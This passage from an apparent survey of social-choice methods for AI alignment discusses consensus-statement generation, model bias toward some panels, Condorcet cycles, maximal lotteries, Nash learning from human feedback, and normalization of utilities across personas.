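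They would give each group a veto in proportion to its size. A group of 30% can block a statement if its members all prefer the same set of alternatives to it, and that set makes up more than 70% of what the model would write. A simple procedure samples many statements, draws voters at random, and has each voter in turn strike out the remaining statement they like least until only one is left. That statement is very likely to escape all such vetoes, or come close. Voters would almost certainly strike out the insult early.

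Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, build fairness into the writing itself. They represent each person by a language model that has read that person's opinion. Such a model gives a probability to every possible next token, meaning a word or part of a word. Person i's utility for a finished statement X is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities:

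U_i(X) = β [log π_i(first token) + log π_i(second token) + …]

Here β is a positive constant, and π_i is the probability that person i's model assigns to each token given the preceding tokens. The method searches for the statement with the highest utility for whoever likes it least. One version uses beam search, which extends unfinished statements one token at a time and keeps the four most promising at each step.

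Blair and Larson tested beam search on three issues from the Habermas Machine's data, using Llama 3.1 8B. They reported perplexity for the worst-off person, which is lower when that person's model assigns the statement a higher probability. Beam search averaged 2.87, compared with 6.35 for the best of four ordinary drafts, 9.67 for a version of the Habermas Machine built on the same small model, and 15.69 for the original system's statements.

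The comparison favors beam search, which optimizes the same quantity the test measures, whereas the Habermas Machine is designed to win human approval. Any predictable sentence also has low perplexity, even one with little substance. Blair and Larson checked a similar score against the ratings of 42 real people and found a positive correlation, which they described as somewhat low.

They also offer a guarantee for a lottery over statements, though not for a single statement. The lottery is chosen to maximize the product of everyone's expected utilities, where utility is the statement's probability, not its logarithm. If 30% of the people took 30% of the lottery's probability and assigned it to statements of their own choice, they couldn't make anyone in their group better off without making someone else in it worse off. The proof is sound, but the exact method has to list every possible statement,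 and the guarantee was tested in a toy language with only 81 possible statements.

### Whether new statements improve on existing ones

The case for generating options depends on a model being able to write something better than what people have already proposed. Fish and colleagues found some support for this when they drew 1,000 random groups of four from their abortion survey and compared a new statement with the four that each group's members had written. They scored each statement by its lowest predicted rating in the group. The new statement scored higher than all four in 61% of cases, compared with the 20% expected if it were no better than theirs.

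De, Gelauff and colleagues (2025), in *Question the Questions*, found more mixed results in 12 sessions where citizens proposed questions for a panel of experts. They scored each slate of questions by dividing the size of the largest group with a justified complaint by the size that entitles a group to a question. A score above 1 means that the slate violates justified representation. Human moderators' slates scored above 1 in six sessions, and the worst scored 2.23. GPT-4o's slates averaged below 1 in nine sessions, and the best of 100 attempts scored below 1 in all 12. But an optimization program that selected from the participants' own questions did better than GPT-4o's best attempt in six sessions, equally well in three and worse in three.

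De and colleagues estimated how much a participant would value a question by how closely its text resembled the participant's own, so these scores are rough. Still, choosing carefully among existing proposals seems to matter about as much as writing new ones. Similarly, Chooi and colleagues found that on all six topics, the statements a veto rule chose from 20 written by individual personas did better than statements a model wrote for the whole group.

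### The model that writes can tilt the result

If one model both writes the statements and predicts how people will rate them, its biases can affect the result twice. It may never write the statement that a group would have liked best, and it may then wrongly predict that the group is satisfied. Blair and Larson describe this as a new form of agenda control. Their method reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a general-purpose model still proposes the tokens from which the search chooses.

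Chooi and colleagues measured such a tilt. GPT-5-mini wrote a statement for each of 100 personas and then ranked all 100 statements on behalf of each persona. The researchers scored a new statement by how easily some group could veto it, with 0 as the best score. A score of 0.28 could mean that 64% of the panel prefer the same 64% of the statements to it. The table gives average scores on abortion.

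| How the statement was chosen or written | Varied panel | Conservative panel |
|---|---|---|
| Veto rule, choosing from 20 personas' statements | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Random persona's statement | 0.061 | 0.175 |
| GPT, told only the topic | 0.010 | 0.278 |
| GPT, told the topic and the personas' profiles | 0.003 | 0.107 |

With a varied panel, the model found common ground without any information about the panel. With a conservative panel, its statements did worse than one picked at random, and giving it the personas' profiles only partly corrected this. The results for conservatives were worst on abortion, but on healthcare the model's statements still beat random ones. This pattern is consistent with the left-leaning political cluster that Mazeika and colleagues found among unedited models. It matters most for a developer whose panel differs from the public that the model writes for by default.

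Fish and colleagues answer such worries with the motto "trust, but verify". Once the model has written a slate, participants vote on it alongside one another's own statements, and the organizers adopt it only if none of those statements reveals a group with a justified complaint. When the participants are real people, this check means a biased model can do little harm. In a panel of personas, a language model would cast the verifying votes too, and a bias in how it plays conservatives would distort the check as well as the slate. A developer could avoid this by having a small sample of real people verify the slate, which would be much less work than asking them to compare hundreds of outcomes.

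### From a slate to a target utility

Even a perfectly representative slate isn't a target utility, because it is text, not numbers. A model can't work out from five statements about abortion how much reduction in global poverty to give up for a cure for a disease. There are at least three ways to get a utility from a slate.

A developer could treat the slate as a set of written principles and train the model to follow them. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* cites similar work by Huang and colleagues from 2024 on implementing principles that came out of a democratic process. But a proportional slate is awkward to use this way because its statements can contradict one another. For example, a model couldn't follow both the pro-choice and the pro-life statements from the abortion survey.

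Fish and colleagues defend such slates because they want each statement to express a whole viewpoint, and a slate of points that everyone accepts would be vague and inoffensive. That is a good reason to allow contradictions in a summary of public opinion, but a model that has to act on the slate must still resolve them. It could follow the side with the most statements, draw a statement at random, or use some other method. The first two are the majority and distributional rules, applied to five statements instead of ten personas. A single consensus statement avoids the contradiction, but it may barely address the questions that divide people.

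The second bridge is to rewrite the new statements as outcomes, add them to the list, and let the panel compare them with the rest. Chooi and colleagues did part of this. They inserted model-written statements into their personas' rankings, but used the rankings to score the statements, not to train a model. Adding outcomes can change the target in unexpected ways. Suppose a model writes a compromise, D, for the ten-persona panel, and every persona ranks it second.

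| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda points without D | 12 | 13 | 5 | |
| Borda points with D | 18 | 16 | 6 | 20 |

D wins, as intended, although six of the ten personas still prefer A. But adding D also moves A ahead of B, because Borda points depend on which other options are on the list. Averaging the personas' utilities avoids this reversal, provided D doesn't change their utilities for A, B and C.

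Finally, a developer could use predicted ratings as utilities. The discriminative query can rate any text, so it could rate each outcome for each persona. For 373 outcomes and 200 personas, that takes about 75,000 predictions, compared with 2.5 million votes for the pairwise questions in *Utility Engineering*. Fish and colleagues already use predicted ratings as utilities, though only to build a slate, and have checked them against real people's answers. Their algorithm depends only on the order of the ratings, so it would produce the same slate if every 6 became a 60, whereas an average would change a lot. Their scale also measures how well a statement captures someone's view, not how much they want something to happen. Blair and Larson's log-probabilities are even less suitable without adjustment, because adding words to an outcome's description usually lowers its utility.

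Of the three, adding new outcomes to the list makes the best use of language models' strengths, and it leaves the judging to the panel. Producing a target still requires one of the other aggregation rules.

A developer could also consult simulated people whenever a user asks a contentious question, instead of setting a fixed target. In *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*, Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026) work out how to choose a few simulated people, perhaps ten, whose answers represent the whole population on that question. They calculate that about 9,000 randomly chosen people would be enough to draw from, even for a population of eight billion, if the share of the population a group needs to be entitled to representation is raised by three percentage points. Their proof assumes that the simulations are accurate, and their experiments tested only how well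 the chosen few represented the other simulations. The approach suits questions such as whether a country should have compulsory military service. It would be harder to use for guiding an agent through a long task, because a different ten people might judge each decision and the agent could leave projects half-finished, as it could when sampling from vote shares.

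## When majority votes form a cycle

A single utility ranks outcomes, so it can represent a panel's majority votes only if those votes fit some ranking. Sometimes they don't, even when every persona's own preferences are consistent. This can happen with only three personas and three outcomes.

| Persona | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
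| 3 | C | A | B |

Personas 1 and 3 prefer A to B, 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each majority is 2 to 1, and together they form a Condorcet cycle. A utility matching these majorities would have to rank A above B, B above C, and C above A, which is impossible.

A Bradley-Terry model can still be fitted to these votes. To predict a vote share of two thirds, it needs a utility gap of log 2, or 0.69. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) use this cycle in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* to show that the model can't match all three vote shares, because the three gaps would have to add up to 2.08, but the gaps from A to B, B to C and C back to A must add up to zero. The best fit instead matches each outcome's average win rate, a condition that Halpern and colleagues derive in their survey. Every outcome here wins 67% of the votes against one rival and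 33% against the other, an average of 50%. All three therefore get the same utility, and the fitted model predicts 50% on every question where the actual vote share is 67%.

Equal utilities are a defensible answer because the three outcomes have exactly the same position in the cycle, so any rule that treats personas alike and outcomes alike must tie them. But a developer who looks only at the fitted utilities can't tell this panel from one whose members are all indifferent. The training loss is little help either, since it is 0.69 and a perfect match would give 0.64.

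A model trained directly on the vote shares could learn all three 67% preferences. An agent that acted on them could be vulnerable to what philosophers call a money pump. If it would pay a little to swap one outcome for another it prefers, it would pay to swap B for A, then A for C, then C for B, and end up with B again and less money.

### Arrow's theorem as a theorem about cycles

Arrow's theorem shows that, like majority voting, any rule that decides each pair of outcomes separately can fail to produce a consistent ranking, unless the rule lets one citizen dictate the result or overrides unanimous preferences.

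Livson, Pritam and Prokopenko (2026), in *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox*, describe recent proofs that make the link to cycles explicit. In one, D'Antoni represents any order of three outcomes as yes-or-no answers to three questions: whether A is above B, B above C, and C above A. Six of the eight possible sets of answers are ordinary rankings, while three yeses or three noes make a cycle. D'Antoni proved that if a rule answers each question without regard to the other two, respects unanimity and has no dictator, it will produce a cycle for some set of rankings. Livson and Prokopenko extended the proof to personas who are indifferent between some outcomes.

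A developer who wants a single utility from any panel therefore has to give something up, usually by letting the votes on other outcomes affect how A compares with B.

### How likely a cycle is

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that a reward function can represent majority preferences if and only if they contain no cycle. The reward only has to be higher for whichever of two options the majority prefers, and needn't match the size of any majority. Such a reward function exists for the ten-persona panel because its majorities rank the options A, B, C, even though no Bradley-Terry utility reproduces its vote shares.

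The proof assumes that no vote is tied. If there is a cycle, the rewards would have to fall at every step around it, which is impossible. If there is no cycle, the options can be ordered so that each beats everything after it, and giving them decreasing numbers in that order produces the reward. Checking groups of three is enough, because every longer cycle contains a cycle of three. For example, suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A. If D beats B, then B, C and D form a cycle. Otherwise, A, B and D do.

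Liu and colleagues then asked how often cycles occur if each voter's ranking is random, with every ranking equally likely. Three voters can rank three options in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways, of which 12 produce a cycle, so the chance is 1 in 18. For a longer list, they divide the options into separate groups of three and calculate the chance that none of the groups is a cycle:

P(no cycle) ≤ (17/18)^⌊n/3⌋

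where n is the number of options and ⌊n/3⌋ is the number of complete groups. The 373 outcomes in *Utility Engineering* make 124 groups, so with three random voters the chance of at least one cycle is above 99.9%. Even this understates the problem, because it ignores all but 124 of the 8.6 million possible groups of three. On average, about 477,000 of them would be cycles.

Adding voters doesn't make cycles less likely if their rankings are completely random. The limiting distribution in Liu and colleagues' proof implies that the chance of a cycle among any three given options rises to 8.8% as the panel becomes very large.

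They also proved that cycles become near certain as options are added and the panel stays the same size under the Luce model, which seems much more realistic because it lets some options be more popular than others. In this model, each voter builds a ranking from the top, picking each next option with probability proportional to its weight. The guarantee weakens quickly as the panel grows. If the largest weight is twice the smallest, the proof guarantees only a (1/24)^m chance that a given group of three options forms a cycle, where m is the number of voters. That is 1 in 13,824 for three voters and 1 in 191 million for six. If the weights differ and the list of options stays the same, the majorities of a large enough panel will follow the weights, and the cycles will disappear.

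### Why real opinion is more orderly

People's rankings have a lot in common. Nearly every persona will presumably prefer a large fall in global poverty to receiving a kayak, and outcomes separated by such large majorities can't form a cycle.

Majority voting can avoid cycles even when personas disagree. Suppose the outcomes are carbon taxes of different sizes, and each persona has a favourite tax and likes others less the further they are from it on either side. With an odd number of personas, these "single-peaked" preferences never produce a cycle, and the middle persona's favourite beats every other option. The preferences in the three-persona cycle can't be single-peaked, because whichever outcome we place between the other two is some persona's last choice.

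Majority votes also avoid cycles if personas differ only in how far left or right they are, and each step to the right changes a given outcome's utility by the same amount. Between any two outcomes, support then switches at most once along the political line, so the majority always agrees with the middle persona. The political map in *Utility Engineering*, where one axis accounted for 74% of the variation, suggests that this assumption roughly holds for policies. It is less plausible for a list that mixes policies with money, diseases and kayaks.

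Election data support the view that cycles at the top are rare. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) counted how many ranked-ballot elections had a Condorcet winner.

| Source of ballots | Elections or polls | Share with a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 538 | 99.6% |
| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 98.7% |
| Australia | 328 | 100% |
| Internet polls | 22,309 | 73.6% |

The internet polls are closer to a small persona panel than the elections are. Those with a Condorcet winner averaged nine options and 33 voters. Some of the polls without one probably had ties instead of cycles, as small electorates often do. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) separates ties from cycles. In its collection, 86% of elections had an option that beat every other, a further 8% had one that at least tied with every other, and 6% had neither. For rankings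 of cities, the shares were 37%, 28% and 35%. So when people judge many options by different standards, majority votes can be far less likely to produce a clear winner than in politics.

*Beyond Arrow* (2026) reports an extreme case in which the "voters" are measures of a language model's performance, such as accuracy and running time. It found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The search covered every set of three measures, which made a cycle easier to find. Speed and accuracy also have much less in common than two citizens do.

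Counting how often there is a majority winner also overstates how often a utility can represent the majority votes, because a target utility has to order the whole list. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three options form a cycle while a fourth beats them all, so there is a clear winner but no utility that represents the majorities. A list of 373 outcomes contains about 8.6 million groups of three, so if only one in 10,000 were a cycle, there would still be about 860 cycles. Liu and colleagues are therefore probably right that no utility fits a long list exactly. This doesn't tell us how badly the best one fits, which matters more in practice.

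The amount of detail also matters. Dong and colleagues studied reward models that first convert each option into a list of numbers. A short list makes different options look the same, which hides disagreements about them. On joke ratings and sushi rankings, longer lists reduced the error from confusing options but increased the error from preferences that no single score can fit. Total error was often lowest at an intermediate length. Similarly, splitting one outcome into ten finer ones may give a developer more information but also more cycles.

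### Cycles among personas

Nobody appears to have published a count of cycles in a panel of personas, though it wouldn't be hard to do. For example, Chooi and colleagues had 100 personas rank 100 statements, which is enough to check every group of three statements for a cycle.

If personas are too alike, as in the Korean panel, their votes will form fewer cycles than people's votes would. But they may also form more, because language models are often inconsistent, whereas the three-persona example assumes that each persona is consistent.

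In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight models to compare 50 items in each of four domains, varying the wording, the order and the labels. In one domain, the models had to choose which of two people a runaway car should kill. GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly chose the old woman over the athlete.

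To check whether noise could explain such results, they used a property that standard random utility models share. If x beats y and y beats z, then x must beat z by at least the larger of those two margins. Nearly every model tested violated this property by more than sampling noise could explain, even when the wording and order were held fixed. A violation needn't be a cycle. The ten-persona panel violates the property because A beats C with 60% of the vote, when the property requires at least 90%.

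Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model's answers mix several consistent rankings, much as a panel's votes do. In their fits, DeepSeek-R1 14B's moral choices required the equivalent of about five rankings, but Gemma 4 31B's required only one. If this is right, even a single persona's preferences may form cycles, as a small panel's votes can. However, the models answered as themselves, and a persona prompt might narrow the mixture.

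More reassuringly, *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports that the same patient profile was the Condorcet winner for each of nine models, including GPT-4o. As with elections, a Condorcet winner doesn't rule out cycles among the other profiles.

### Cycles that come from the draw

Some cycles in a dataset combine votes from different panels. *Utility Engineering* drew six new personas for every question, so the majorities for A over B, B over C and C over A each came from a different panel.

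Suppose the simulated population prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, each by 60 to 40, so its preferences contain no cycle. If each comparison is put to six new personas, the three results will still form a cycle 7% of the time. With 25 new personas per comparison, the chance rises to 13% because 25 votes can't tie. It falls to under 2% with 100 personas and to nearly zero with 1,000.

Evenly split questions produce cycles more often. If the population divides 50–50 on all three questions and an odd number of new personas answers each one, the majorities are three independent coin tosses, which form a cycle one time in four. A fixed panel of three personas with random rankings produces a cycle only one time in 18, because each persona's three answers must be consistent with one another. Liu and colleagues criticize a 1973 model for treating every pairwise vote as a separate coin toss, with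 no individual rankings behind it. The objection is fair for elections, but the model describes the *Utility Engineering* design quite well on questions that split the population evenly.

A developer can distinguish the two kinds of cycle by asking more personas. Cycles that come from the random draw of personas fade as the panels grow, and true ones become clearer. The developer can also fit the best single utility, simulate panels of the same size from it, and check whether the real votes contain more cycles than the simulated ones. If they don't, the cycles need no repair, and fitting one utility is the right way to remove the noise. *Utility Engineering* compared about 9% of all pairs. If it chose them at random, around 6,700 groups of three outcomes would have votes on all three pairs, which is plenty for this test.

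### Rules that break a cycle

An aggregation method needs a rule for resolving true cycles. One such cycle occurred in the 2022 school board election in Oakland, California. According to Todd and Volić, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick head-to-head by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46.

| Rule | Result in Oakland |
|---|---|
| Copeland | Three-way tie |
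| Kemeny | Hutchinson, Resnick, Manigo |
| Ranked pairs | Hutchinson, Resnick, Manigo |
| Borda, from total margins | Resnick (+258), Hutchinson (+253), Manigo (−511) |
| Maximal lottery | Hutchinson 62%, Manigo 33%, Resnick 5% |

The Copeland rule scores each outcome by the number of pairwise contests it wins, and a developer can use that score directly as a utility. But the score ignores the size of each majority, and it ties all three outcomes in a simple three-way cycle, since each has one win. An outcome's score also depends on which other outcomes are on the list.

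The Kemeny rule picks the ranking that overrides the fewest individual votes. In Oakland, it overrides Manigo's narrow win over Hutchinson. With 373 outcomes, the number of possible rankings has about 800 digits, and no known method quickly finds the best one in every case. Approximations may be good enough, because the choice of rule often matters little when preferences are mostly consistent. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, the Kemeny ranking was identical to a ranking by win rate for most models.

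Ranked pairs accepts majorities from widest to narrowest, skipping any that would complete a cycle. It is much easier to compute than Kemeny and usually overrides only narrow majorities. But in the three-persona cycle, all the majorities are equally wide, so it needs an arbitrary tie-break. Any strict ranking it produces will contradict two of the three personas on at least one question.

Kemeny and ranked pairs also produce only an order. Someone still has to decide how far apart the utilities should be, which affects what an agent would give up for a chance of something better. Spacing the outcomes evenly is simple, but it puts the same utility gap between adjacent outcomes whether citizens were almost evenly split or unanimous.

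It is unclear how much the choice among these rules matters. Todd and Volić compared several in the 16 political elections that lacked a Condorcet winner. Apart from two elections with ties, ranked pairs picked the same winner as the Schulze method and minimax, which chooses the option whose worst defeat is smallest. Their own rule, BallotRank, which adapts the algorithm Google developed to rank web pages, agreed with the others in only six elections. Ranked pairs, the Schulze method and minimax always pick the Condorcet winner when there is one, and BallotRank did so with its usual settings in every election they tested, so the rules differ mainly when the votes are contradictory.

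### Maximal lotteries

A maximal lottery doesn't break the cycle. It assigns a probability to each outcome so that no other lottery would beat it in a vote, on average. For each pair, let the margin be

M(x, y) = share preferring x to y − share preferring y to x

A lottery p is maximal if, for every other lottery q, drawing x from p and y from q gives an average margin of at least zero. It is enough to check this against each single outcome y, because any other lottery is a mixture of those. Finding p is therefore a linear program, a standard problem that computers solve quickly even with hundreds of outcomes:

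- Every probability p(x) is at least zero.
- The probabilities add up to 1.
- For every outcome y, the sum of p(x) × M(x, y) over all x is at least zero.

In the three-persona cycle, every majority wins by a margin of 1/3. A loses to C and beats B, so the condition for A requires C's probability to be at least as high as B's. Likewise, the condition for B requires A's probability to be at least as high as C's, and the condition for C requires B's to be at least as high as A's. All three conditions hold only if the probabilities are equal, so each outcome gets one third.

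Such a lottery always exists. *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) explains this by treating the choice as a game. Two players each pick a lottery, and the player whose outcome the public prefers gains the majority margin from the other. The game is symmetric, so by von Neumann's minimax theorem each player has a strategy, the maximal lottery, that never loses on average.

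When the margins in a three-way cycle are unequal, each outcome's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. In Oakland, Resnick had the most first-choice votes and the widest win, but he has only a 5% chance because the contest between his two rivals was close. Manigo, who had the fewest first-choice votes, has a 33% chance.

A maximal lottery gives a Condorcet winner a probability of 1, however narrow its victories, so A is certain to be chosen in the ten-persona panel. The lottery therefore doesn't generally preserve the spread of opinion. It randomizes only when there is no Condorcet winner, which limits the usual objections to random choice but doesn't remove them.

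Like a majority label, a maximal lottery can also change abruptly when a narrow victory becomes a narrow defeat. Ma and colleagues, who use the method to choose among AI agents, add a penalty that makes the solution unique and limits how much an error in the margins can change it. With this penalty, the result is no longer exactly a maximal lottery.

### Nash learning from human feedback

A linear program needs a fixed list of options, and a language model can write far too many replies to list. Google DeepMind's Nash learning from human feedback instead approximates the maximal lottery through training. A model first learns to predict how often people would prefer one reply to another. A language model then plays the game against versions of itself, learning to write replies that people would prefer to its opponent's. In practice, developers also penalize both players for moving away from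 the original model, so the result lies between that model and the maximal lottery.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, proved that without this penalty, the method yields a maximal lottery if indifferent people choose at random. They tested the idea on Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model, with 2,048 simulated comparisons of red, green and blue. When the preferences formed the three-way cycle, a training method of this kind taught the model to name each colour about a third of the time. Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback taught it to name one colour every time, green in this run. The preferences didn't favour green, but small accidents in training gave it a slightly higher reward, and optimizing for that reward led the model to always choose it.

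Another test showed the benefit of ignoring irrelevant options. Three fifths of the simulated people preferred blue to red, and both methods chose blue when these were the only colours. Adding green made the standard method switch to red, while the Nash method stayed with blue. These tests gave clean results, but they used one prompt and three one-word answers, so they don't show that the Nash method works for complex replies.

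Liu and colleagues see the method as a way to preserve minority opinions, because its solution mixes several replies whenever there is no Condorcet winner. Under their random model, there usually isn't one. But in elections like those Todd and Volić studied, there is almost always a Condorcet winner, and the method would put all its probability on it. The method might preserve more variety among chatbot replies, where there are far more options and many are nearly equal.

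Maximal lotteries also have good welfare guarantees under some assumptions, but they are poorly suited to producing one utility. A lottery over all 373 outcomes gives most of them a probability of zero, which leaves them unranked. Its probabilities also can't serve as utilities, since Manigo beat Hutchinson but got a lower probability. If a developer instead computed a new lottery for each set of options the model faces, training on A-or-B questions would be the same as training on majority labels, because the maximal lottery over two options is just the majority winner. The model would then learn the cycle.

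Averaging utilities avoids cycles because the averages are numbers, which always have an order. It can also break a tie by using how strongly each persona prefers one option to another, which the votes don't record. Suppose each persona in the three-way cycle gives its first choice a utility of 1 and its last choice 0. Personas 1 and 2 give their second choices 0.5, but persona 3, who ranks C first, gives A 0.9. The means are then 0.63 for A and 0.50 for B and C, so A wins because persona 3 likes it almost as much as C. But this result depends on a utility of 0.9 meaning the same for persona 3 as for the other two.

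## Putting personas' utilities on a common scale

Rescaling a persona's utilities leaves its choices unchanged but can change which option has the highest mean utility across the panel. In the ten-persona panel, C has the highest mean if R's utilities for A, B and C are 0, 1 and 20, but B does if they are divided by 20 to give 0, 0.05 and 1. A raw mean therefore has no fixed meaning until someone decides how many of R's units equal one of P's.

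Some comparisons between people are possible. Almost everyone would agree that a broken leg is worse for one person than a missed bus is for another. But this judgment relies on knowing how injuries and delays affect people, and a record of each person's preferences doesn't contain that information.

### What sets the scale in a fitted model

In a Bradley-Terry fit, a utility gap of 1 always means that the persona picks the better outcome about 73% of the time, so the unit is a fixed amount of consistency. An old argument supports using such a unit. The economist Francis Edgeworth proposed in 1881 that just-noticeable differences, the smallest improvements a person can detect, should count equally for everyone. *Fair Utilitarianism* (Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2021) lists his proposal among four ways of comparing utilities. If we call a difference just noticeable when a person picks the better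 option 73% of the time, then adding up Bradley-Terry utilities follows Edgeworth's proposal.

The argument is weak for personas because their consistency depends on technical settings. A language model samples each reply at random, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the sampling is. Halving the temperature doubles every gap in the fitted utilities, but it would be odd to conclude that the persona cares twice as much. For example, a persona that chose A 73% of the time would now choose it 88% of the time.

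A persona that gives the same answer every time is the extreme case. No finite utility gap predicts a probability of 100%, so an uncorrected fit would widen the gap forever. A common remedy is to add half an imaginary answer to each side, which gives a gap of 3.0 after ten identical answers and 5.3 after a hundred. Consistency therefore makes the persona's preference look intense, and more so the more often the developer asks. Consistency may also reflect the model's confidence about a type of person. If the model answers consistently for familiar stereotypes and less consistently for unusual profiles, a raw average will give the stereotypes more weight.

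The Thurstone model doesn't fix the unit of utility, because doubling every mean and standard deviation changes none of its probabilities. In describing their fitting procedure, Mazeika and colleagues explain how they chose which pairs to ask about, but not how they fixed the unit. They report that their utilities lie roughly between −3 and 3.

Most of their analysis doesn't need a common unit, because they compare models by cosine similarity and correlation, which don't change if one model's utilities all double. They also found correlations above 0.99 between utilities fitted at different temperatures, but for the same reason these can't show whether temperature changed the scale. One measure that does depend on the unit is the standard deviation between models' utilities, which they report is smaller among capable models, as evidence that those models have similar values. Their target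 for editing avoids the problem because it consists of vote shares, but a developer who wants a mean utility has to choose a unit.

### Three ways to rescale

The formula for range normalization is

u′(x) = (u(x) − lowest utility) / (highest utility − lowest utility)

Variance normalization instead gives every persona's utilities a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the list of outcomes:

u′(x) = (u(x) − mean) / standard deviation

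R's utilities have a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 9.2, so they become −0.76, −0.65 and 1.41. P's become 1.22, 0 and −1.22.

Anchoring uses two reference outcomes, r₀ and r₁, that everyone ranks in the same order, and treats the gap between them as equal for all:

u′(x) = (u(x) − u(r₀)) / (u(r₁) − u(r₀))

No two of A, B and C can serve as anchors, because the personas disagree about how to rank each pair. Suppose the developer adds two outcomes as anchors: "nothing changes", with a utility of 0 for everyone, and "a stranger recovers from a serious illness", with a utility of 0.5 for the P and Q personas. If R gives the recovery a utility of 10, R's numbers were large only because it used a larger scale. If R gives it a utility of 1, R cares twenty times as much about C as about the stranger's recovery.

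| Method | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range normalization | 0.600 | 0.605 | 0.250 | B |
| Variance normalization | 0.291 | 0.302 | −0.594 | B |
| Anchors, R values the recovery at 10 | 1.20 | 1.21 | 0.50 | B |
| Anchors, R values the recovery at 1 | 1.20 | 1.30 | 2.30 | C |

Anchoring is the only method that can detect, through further questions, that R cares more than the others. But its results depend heavily on the choice of anchors. If a callous P persona valued the stranger's recovery at 0.05 instead of 0.5, its other preferences would get ten times the weight. It seems safer to choose anchors that matter about equally to everyone, such as changes in a person's own basic welfare.

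For money, Fleurbaey and Zuber propose giving everyone's utility the same level and slope at the poverty line, so that an extra dollar there counts equally for all. Let x be a person's consumption as a multiple of the poverty line, and suppose a cautious person's utility is ln x and a bolder person's is 2√x − 2. Both slopes are 1 at the line. They are 2 and 1.4 at half the line, and 0.5 and 0.7 at twice the line. Anyone below the line therefore has a stronger claim to the next dollar than anyone above it.

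Rescaling utilities between 0 and 1 can favor a richer person over a poorer one. Suppose utility runs from 0 at no consumption to 1 at the poverty line, and two people's utilities are √x and x, where x is consumption as a share of the poverty line. Near the line, an extra dollar adds about half as much to the first person's utility as to the second's. Maximizing total utility would therefore give the dollar to the second person even if they were just above the line and the first, who is more risk-averse, were just below it. Fleurbaey and Zuber find this odd. Applying their method to a panel would mean asking every persona, including the rich ones, to imagine living at the poverty line.

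### The axioms for range normalization

Economists call the sum of range-normalized utilities relative utilitarianism, and several theorems support it. *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) showed that it is the only rule that satisfies weakened versions of Arrow's axioms for preferences over lotteries. Arrow's requirement that the ranking of x and y depend only on people's preferences between those two outcomes had to be weakened, because we can judge how strongly someone prefers x to y only by comparing them with other outcomes.

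Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, give a simpler version. They ask how much of one person's chance of their best outcome the group would give up to raise another person's chance of theirs. If the group satisfies Harsanyi's assumptions, with a Pareto condition strong enough to make every weight positive, three further axioms make this trade-off one for one:

- Separability: the trade-off between two people doesn't depend on anyone else's preferences.
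- Invariance: it doesn't change when people change their minds only about redundant outcomes, meaning those that everyone considers equivalent to the same lottery over the others.
- Anonymity: the rule treats everyone alike.

These axioms exclude some policies that a developer might want. Separability rules out giving people extra weight because their views are unusual, though Börgers and Choo note that such weighting could protect minorities. Invariance and separability together rule out giving people less weight because they have bad taste. Börgers and Choo present the axioms as a description of how a planner might choose and don't argue that they are fair.

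Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, derive equal weights from a moral principle. Suppose Ann is indifferent between x and a lottery with an 80% chance of her best outcome and a 20% chance of her worst. For y, the chance of her best outcome is 70%, so her strength of preference for x over y is 0.1. If Bob prefers y to x by 0.1 and everyone else is indifferent, the impartiality axiom requires the group to be indifferent between x and y. Harsanyi's theorem makes the group's utility a weighted sum of individual utilities, so 0.1 times Ann's weight must equal 0.1 times Bob's. Repeating this for every pair of people makes all the weights equal.

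The proof is short because the axiom already assumes that moving a tenth of the way from worst to best matters as much for Ann as for Bob. Karni and Weymark call this a normative judgment that treats people as having equal capacities for well-being "even if they do not", and they don't claim that their theorem makes a compelling case for using the rule.

*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) explains why outcomes outside the immediate choice should matter. In an example taken from another economist, four of five children prefer x to y because x gives each of them 1,001 toys instead of 1,000. The fifth child has a fatal illness that only y would cure, but the votes favour x by 4 to 1. To see how little the extra toy matters to the four, we have to compare x and y with another outcome, such as one of those four children dying.

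Two theorems rely on the notion of a comparable outcome, which is one that every person considers no better than the best of the remaining outcomes and no worse than the worst. In the first theorem, preferences about unavailable outcomes can't affect the ranking, but removing an available outcome may change it unless that outcome is comparable. This leads to range normalization over the available outcomes. In the second, which outcomes are available can't affect the ranking, but preferences about unavailable outcomes may, unless those outcomes are comparable. This leads to range normalization over all possible outcomes.

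For utility editing, it matters a lot whether range normalization uses only the outcomes on the menu or all outcomes. When the menu contains only A and B, the menu version gives 1 to the outcome a persona prefers and 0 to the other. Adding these numbers counts votes, so with two outcomes the menu version is majority voting, which can produce cycles across pairs. Peitler and Schlag recommend the menu version for bargaining and the version over all outcomes for policymaking, where decisions come one after another and should be consistent. A developer who wants one utility for a long list of outcomes needs the version over all outcomes.

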